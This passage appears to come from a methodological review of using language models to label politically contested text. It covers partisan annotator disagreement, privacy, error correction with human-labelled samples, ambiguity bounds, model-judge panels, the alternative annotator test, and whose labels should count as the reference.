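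Xia and colleagues tested this on tweets labelled for ideology on 12 topics, such as migration and military force. After learning from 20% of the labels, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 44.9% to 65.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 47.0% to 66.8%. When prompted with five examples of each label instead, the models reached only 48.9% and 54.4%, but the comparison is uneven because the prompts contained far fewer labelled tweets than the method learned from.

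The results don't show that the method can match a particular annotator. The method learned from the dataset's labels as a whole, and the paper reports no results for individuals or for annotators grouped by ideology. Before the adjustment, Qwen labelled almost every tweet "left", so much of the gain could have come from correcting this general bias. Adding a constant to each score would correct some of the bias without using the model's internal activity, but Xia and colleagues did not report this simpler version.

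The method may also need more data than one annotator can provide. Each of the two numbers depends on a weight for every unit in a layer of the model, which makes about 8,000 weights in total for Llama 3 8B, although Xia and colleagues describe the method as having only a handful of parameters. Fitting one adjustment per party would be more realistic. The LGBTQ+ comments would suit a test of this, since Pofcher and colleagues have already trained a separate model on each party's labels.

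### New annotators and privacy

A project can build a history for a new annotator by asking them to label a few posts first. In the toxicity data, up to eight earlier labels provided 87% of the information that up to 32 provided. A short set of opening posts may therefore be more useful than a question about party, at least for labels that depend mostly on how strict the annotator is.

An annotator's past answers or labels can reveal their politics even if nobody asks about it. The survey clusters separated conservatives from liberals using only people's answers, and labels on political posts could do the same. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted annotators' demographics from the other information about them, so deleting the demographic columns may not keep those attributes private. If the columns stay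 in the dataset, a unique combination of attributes can identify a person.

Value profiles state such inferences in plain language. Sorensen and colleagues point out that annotators could then read and correct them, but that people may not want their values exposed. They also note that different values can explain the same ratings. A stored profile could therefore contain a wrong guess about someone's politics. Storing only which of eight clusters a person belongs to reveals less, and kept 46% of the available information on toxicity and 77% on the survey. But the survey clusters still partly reveal ideology. Cai and Zafarani argue that real applications should use demographic information only with informed consent and strong privacy protections.

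Affiliation is the only usable information when a dataset records party but doesn't show which labels came from the same person, or when each person gave only one label. The same applies when a researcher wants to estimate how a party's supporters would label posts but can't recruit any of them. In these cases, affiliation is likely to help most with posts that resemble questions of political opinion.

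## Can research that relies on contested model labels be corrected for their errors?

Researchers can correct their results for a model's errors by having people label a random sample of the texts. The correction moves a result towards what those people would have found if they had labelled every text, so for contested labels the corrected result depends on who labels the sample. When Democrats and Republicans label it differently, each group's labels produce a separate corrected result.

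### How errors distort a comparison between the parties

Suppose a researcher compares posts by Democratic and Republican politicians, and 20% of each party's posts are toxic by the standard the researcher has chosen. A model catches 90% of the toxic posts from both parties, but it wrongly flags 5% of the Democrats' other posts and 15% of the Republicans'. The model would report these shares of toxic posts:

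Democrats: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

Republicans: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30%

The model labels 90% of the posts correctly but produces a false gap of eight percentage points. Labelling more posts only makes that gap look more certain. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. A model's errors could plausibly differ by party whenever a post reveals its author's party, because party names alone changed the models' labels in Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment.

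Errors that affect both parties' posts equally don't create a gap, but they shrink a real one:

measured gap = true gap × (share of toxic posts caught − share of other posts wrongly flagged)

Zephyr is the small model whose errors on hateful tweets cancelled out in Kotte's overall total. Its labels would shrink any gap between two groups of posters to 44% of its true size (68% − 24%).

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the reference labels, which mostly came from people, and again with labels from 18 models, using several prompts. The table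 shows how often the conclusions differed.

| Source of labels | Found a difference where the reference showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes it as the share of all 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong. The risk ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

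Researchers who can choose among models and prompts can also easily get the result they want. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. When they allowed only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses. They recommend choosing models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

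These figures do not directly estimate error rates for contested labels, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed so that they could treat the remaining labels as correct. When calculating error rates, they also counted a change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 as a changed conclusion, although the two results are nearly the same. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may make fewer errors.

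### Correction with a random sample

Egami and colleagues call their correction design-based supervised learning. A researcher has the model label every text, draws a random sample for people to label, and calculates a corrected value for each text:

corrected value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, and π is the probability that the text is sampled. R is 1 if the text is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. In the simplest version, g is the model's own label. Egami and colleagues instead train a second predictor on the human labels and apply it only to texts outside its training data.

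For texts outside the sample, R is 0 and the corrected value is just the prediction. For texts in the sample, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/π so that it also represents the texts nobody checked. If one text in 100 is sampled and the model missed a toxic post in the sample, that post's corrected value is 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100. Such values make sense only in averages and regressions, so a platform can't use the method to decide whether to remove a particular post.

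When every text has the same chance of entering the sample, the average corrected value is:

corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample)

Prediction-powered inference, which Egami and colleagues describe as a similar framework, corrects an average in the same way. The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample. The sample can include extra posts on which models disagree, but it can't be limited to those posts, because the others would then have no chance of entering it.

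Egami and colleagues tested the correction on 17 datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On toxicity, the uncorrected model's estimate of the share of toxic texts was off by 34.8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate had an average error of zero. But the corrected estimates varied almost as much between samples as estimates from the 100 human labels alone, because the model was right on only 57% of texts. On misinformation, where the model was right on 78%, 100 human labels with the correction were about as informative as 135 human labels alone.

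The correction also makes researchers more likely to miss real differences. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods reduced false findings to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. The corrected confidence intervals are wider because they include uncertainty about the model's errors. With 250 hand-labelled posts from each party and a model that disagrees with the annotators on 16% of them, the margin of error for a gap between the parties is about seven percentage points, so researchers would usually miss a real gap of four points.

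### Two references, two corrected results

Suppose a model marks 30% of posts as toxic, both in the corpus and in the sample. Democrats mark 34% of the sample and Republicans 22%. The corrected share is:

with Democrats as the reference: 30% + (34% − 30%) = 34%

with Republicans as the reference: 30% + (22% − 30%) = 22%

Both calculations are correct. The first estimates how many posts Democrats would call toxic, and the second estimates how many Republicans would. Neither shows which party's labels a study of toxicity should use.

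The choice can even reverse a comparison. Suppose Democratic and Republican politicians wrote equal numbers of these posts, and the shares differ as follows:

| Labels | Posts by Democratic politicians | Posts by Republican politicians | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, uncorrected | 26% | 34% | 30% |
| Corrected to Democratic annotators | 28% | 40% | 34% |
| Corrected to Republican annotators | 24% | 20% | 22% |

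Republican politicians' posts are 12 points more toxic when Democrats' labels are the reference, but four points less toxic when Republicans' labels are. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

Using a mixed group of annotators can hide the problem. If two thirds of the annotators were Democrats and each post received one label, people would mark about 30% of the sample as toxic (2/3 × 34% + 1/3 × 22%). The correction would be zero and the model would appear unbiased, even though it overstates toxicity by Republicans' standards and understates it by Democrats'. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate reference labels, which may not be feasible to obtain in some settings.

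### Bounds when no single label is correct

Nakamura and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a single correct label for every text. A researcher decides which texts are ambiguous, meaning that more than one label is defensible under the written rules. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the upper bound counts every one as "yes":

lower bound = average of (1 − A) × Y

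upper bound = average of [(1 − A) × Y + A]

A is 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one, and Y is the observed label. If 18% of posts are clearly toxic and 20% are ambiguous, the share of toxic posts is between 18% and 38%. That range includes both the Republicans' 22% and the Democrats' 34%.

People need to check only a random subset of the corpus for ambiguity. Several models label every text, and the researcher uses disagreement between them to predict which texts are ambiguous. The researcher then uses the human checks to correct these predictions, with the same kind of formula that Egami and colleagues use for labels.

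The method assumes that the observed labels on clear texts are correct, although Nakamura and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. It also assumes that the reviewers can recognize ambiguity. If they treat a clear text as ambiguous, the bounds become wider than necessary, but if they miss an ambiguous one, the bounds may exclude a defensible answer. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to count a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reading. For political labels, this is a good reason to include reviewers from both parties, because Democrats alone might not realize that a Republican's reading is defensible.

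Bounds can be too wide to settle a comparison. Suppose that, in the same example, 19% of Democratic politicians' posts are clearly toxic and 13% are ambiguous, compared with 17% and 27% for Republican politicians. The toxic share could be 19% to 32% for Democrats and 17% to 44% for Republicans, so the Republican share could be anywhere from 15 points lower to 25 points higher than the Democratic share. The bounds also treat a post that divides people 95 to 5 the same as one that divides them evenly, so they give the range of defensible answers but not how many people hold each view.

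### Panels of several models

Combining several models' labels helps when the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of texts and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 20%. Agreement among models therefore doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a bias. In the study of US election posts, for example, the models agreed with each other on hate speech much more than they agreed with the human majority.

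In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to balance a panel of judges by choosing models with different political leanings. Eight models responded to 20 role-play scenarios, such as a city declaring itself a sanctuary for immigrants. The judges scored how strongly each response showed ten values, five liberal and five conservative. Among the judges, earlier results from the same project had placed Grok-4.1 furthest to the right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest to the left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them. The judges agreed closely, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91.

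The researchers also gave the judges three test responses. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the left-leaning response averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5. Scores for the balanced response had a standard deviation of only 1.6, so checking whether the judges agreed would not have revealed that they all placed it left of centre.

This could reflect a bias the judges share or an off-centre scale. One of the ten values is nuanced pragmatism. If it counts as liberal, a balanced response would score left of centre because it is balanced. With only one balanced response and no human scores, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

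The panel also covered a narrow political range. Among the eight models in the role-play, Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero, and the other seven averaged between 25 and 39. If the judges' leanings are similar to those in the role-play, the panel runs from roughly the centre to the left and has no clearly conservative member.

A panel with a wider range of leanings still wouldn't be equivalent to a group of Democrats and Republicans. Khetan and Khetan measured leaning from how models behave in a scenario, and a model's political answers have poorly predicted how it scores television news. The judges also had to identify the values in a text, which people with different politics can often agree on, whereas whether a post is hateful is part of what they dispute. A panel could stand in for both parties only if its labels matched each party's real labels on disputed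 posts, including how often each side objects.

Panels of models are still useful for finding ambiguous texts and for checking whether a result changes when a different model labels the data. Models that all give the same result may still share an error, so the researcher needs human labels as well.

### Deciding whether a model may replace people

The test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the model with each annotator in turn, by checking which of the two agrees with more of the other annotators on each text. The researcher calculates two shares:

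ρ(model) = share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person

ρ(person) = share of texts on which the person does at least as well as the model

Ties count towards both ρ(model) and ρ(person). The model beats that person if ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The paper suggests setting ε to 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. To pass, the model must beat at least half of the annotators.

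The paper proves that a model that always gives the majority label, even when the label is contested, gets the best possible score on the test.

A balanced panel of annotators doesn't solve this. Suppose everyone agrees on 80 of 100 posts, but on the other 20 all the Democrats give one answer and all the Republicans give the other. The table shows how many annotators a completely partisan model would beat with an allowance of 0.1.

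| Annotators | Model that always sides with Democrats | Model that always sides with Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Four Democrats, two Republicans | 6 of 6, passes | 2 of 6, fails |
| Three Democrats, three Republicans | 6 of 6, passes | 6 of 6, passes |
| Three Republicans | 0 of 3, fails | 3 of 3, passes |

When the panel has three Democrats and three Republicans, both partisan models pass. If the researcher leaves out a Democrat, the model that sides with Republicans agrees with three of the five remaining annotators on each disputed post, while the omitted Democrat would agree with only two. If the researcher leaves out a Republican, the model ties with that person on every post. Only a separate test within each party shows that a model fails to represent one of the parties.

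Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test as another safeguard for datasets that don't record annotators' groups. In this version, a model also fails if replacing a human label with the model's raises agreement too much, since the model's labels may be masking real differences between people. Agreement rose in 49 of the 71 cases in which a model passed the standard test with step-by-step prompting, so the added condition matters in practice. The stricter test can show that a model reduces disagreement, but it can't identify whose views the model leaves out.

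Models often fail even the standard test. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on up to 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations. None passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the dataset whose labels are most like those that liberals and conservatives disagree on.

A model's labels may still need correction after it passes the test. The test measures agreement across all texts combined, so a model can pass while making more errors on one party's posts than on the other's. A researcher comparing the parties would need human labels for a random sample of posts from each.

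### Whose labels should count

Researchers usually measure a model's errors against the annotators' majority label. If the annotators were a random sample of the public, following the majority would at least have a democratic justification. But many datasets use crowd workers without balancing them by politics, so the majority may depend mostly on who signed up. Even with a representative sample, a group that is always outvoted has no effect on the results.

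Balancing the panel keeps its party mix from depending on who happened to be recruited, but equal representation is also a political choice. It gives a small party the same weight as a large one and doesn't settle how many independents to include. In the toxicity example, a balanced average would be 28%, which matches neither party's view. In a balanced vote, independents can decide the result. In Pofcher and colleagues' data, independents agreed with Democrats more than with Republicans, so Republicans were probably outvoted most often, even though each group had one annotator per comment.

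Others would give more weight to the people a post targets. The paper on the alternative annotator test makes a similar point, that often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognizes the offensive content in hate speech. This argument is strongest when a post clearly targets a group and the study is about harm to that group. It is harder to apply to politics. Republicans and Democrats would each judge attacks on their own party, so the standard would change from post to post. For a post about abortion or immigration, people could also disagree about who is affected.

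Researchers can report results separately for each group instead of choosing one group's labels. If Republican politicians' posts were more toxic by both parties' labels, a researcher could report that finding without deciding whose standard is right. If the direction changed with the labels used, as in the example above, readers would know that the conclusion depends on the reference. This approach requires a larger human sample, with enough annotators from each party, and the results can still hide disagreement within a party.

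Separate reporting is usually the best of these options for research, because a study can present two results. A platform that must keep or remove a post can't do that, so it has to choose one reference and should say which. In either case, it is better to choose before seeing the results. Otherwise, researchers can pick the reference that gives the conclusion they want, just as they can with a model or a prompt.
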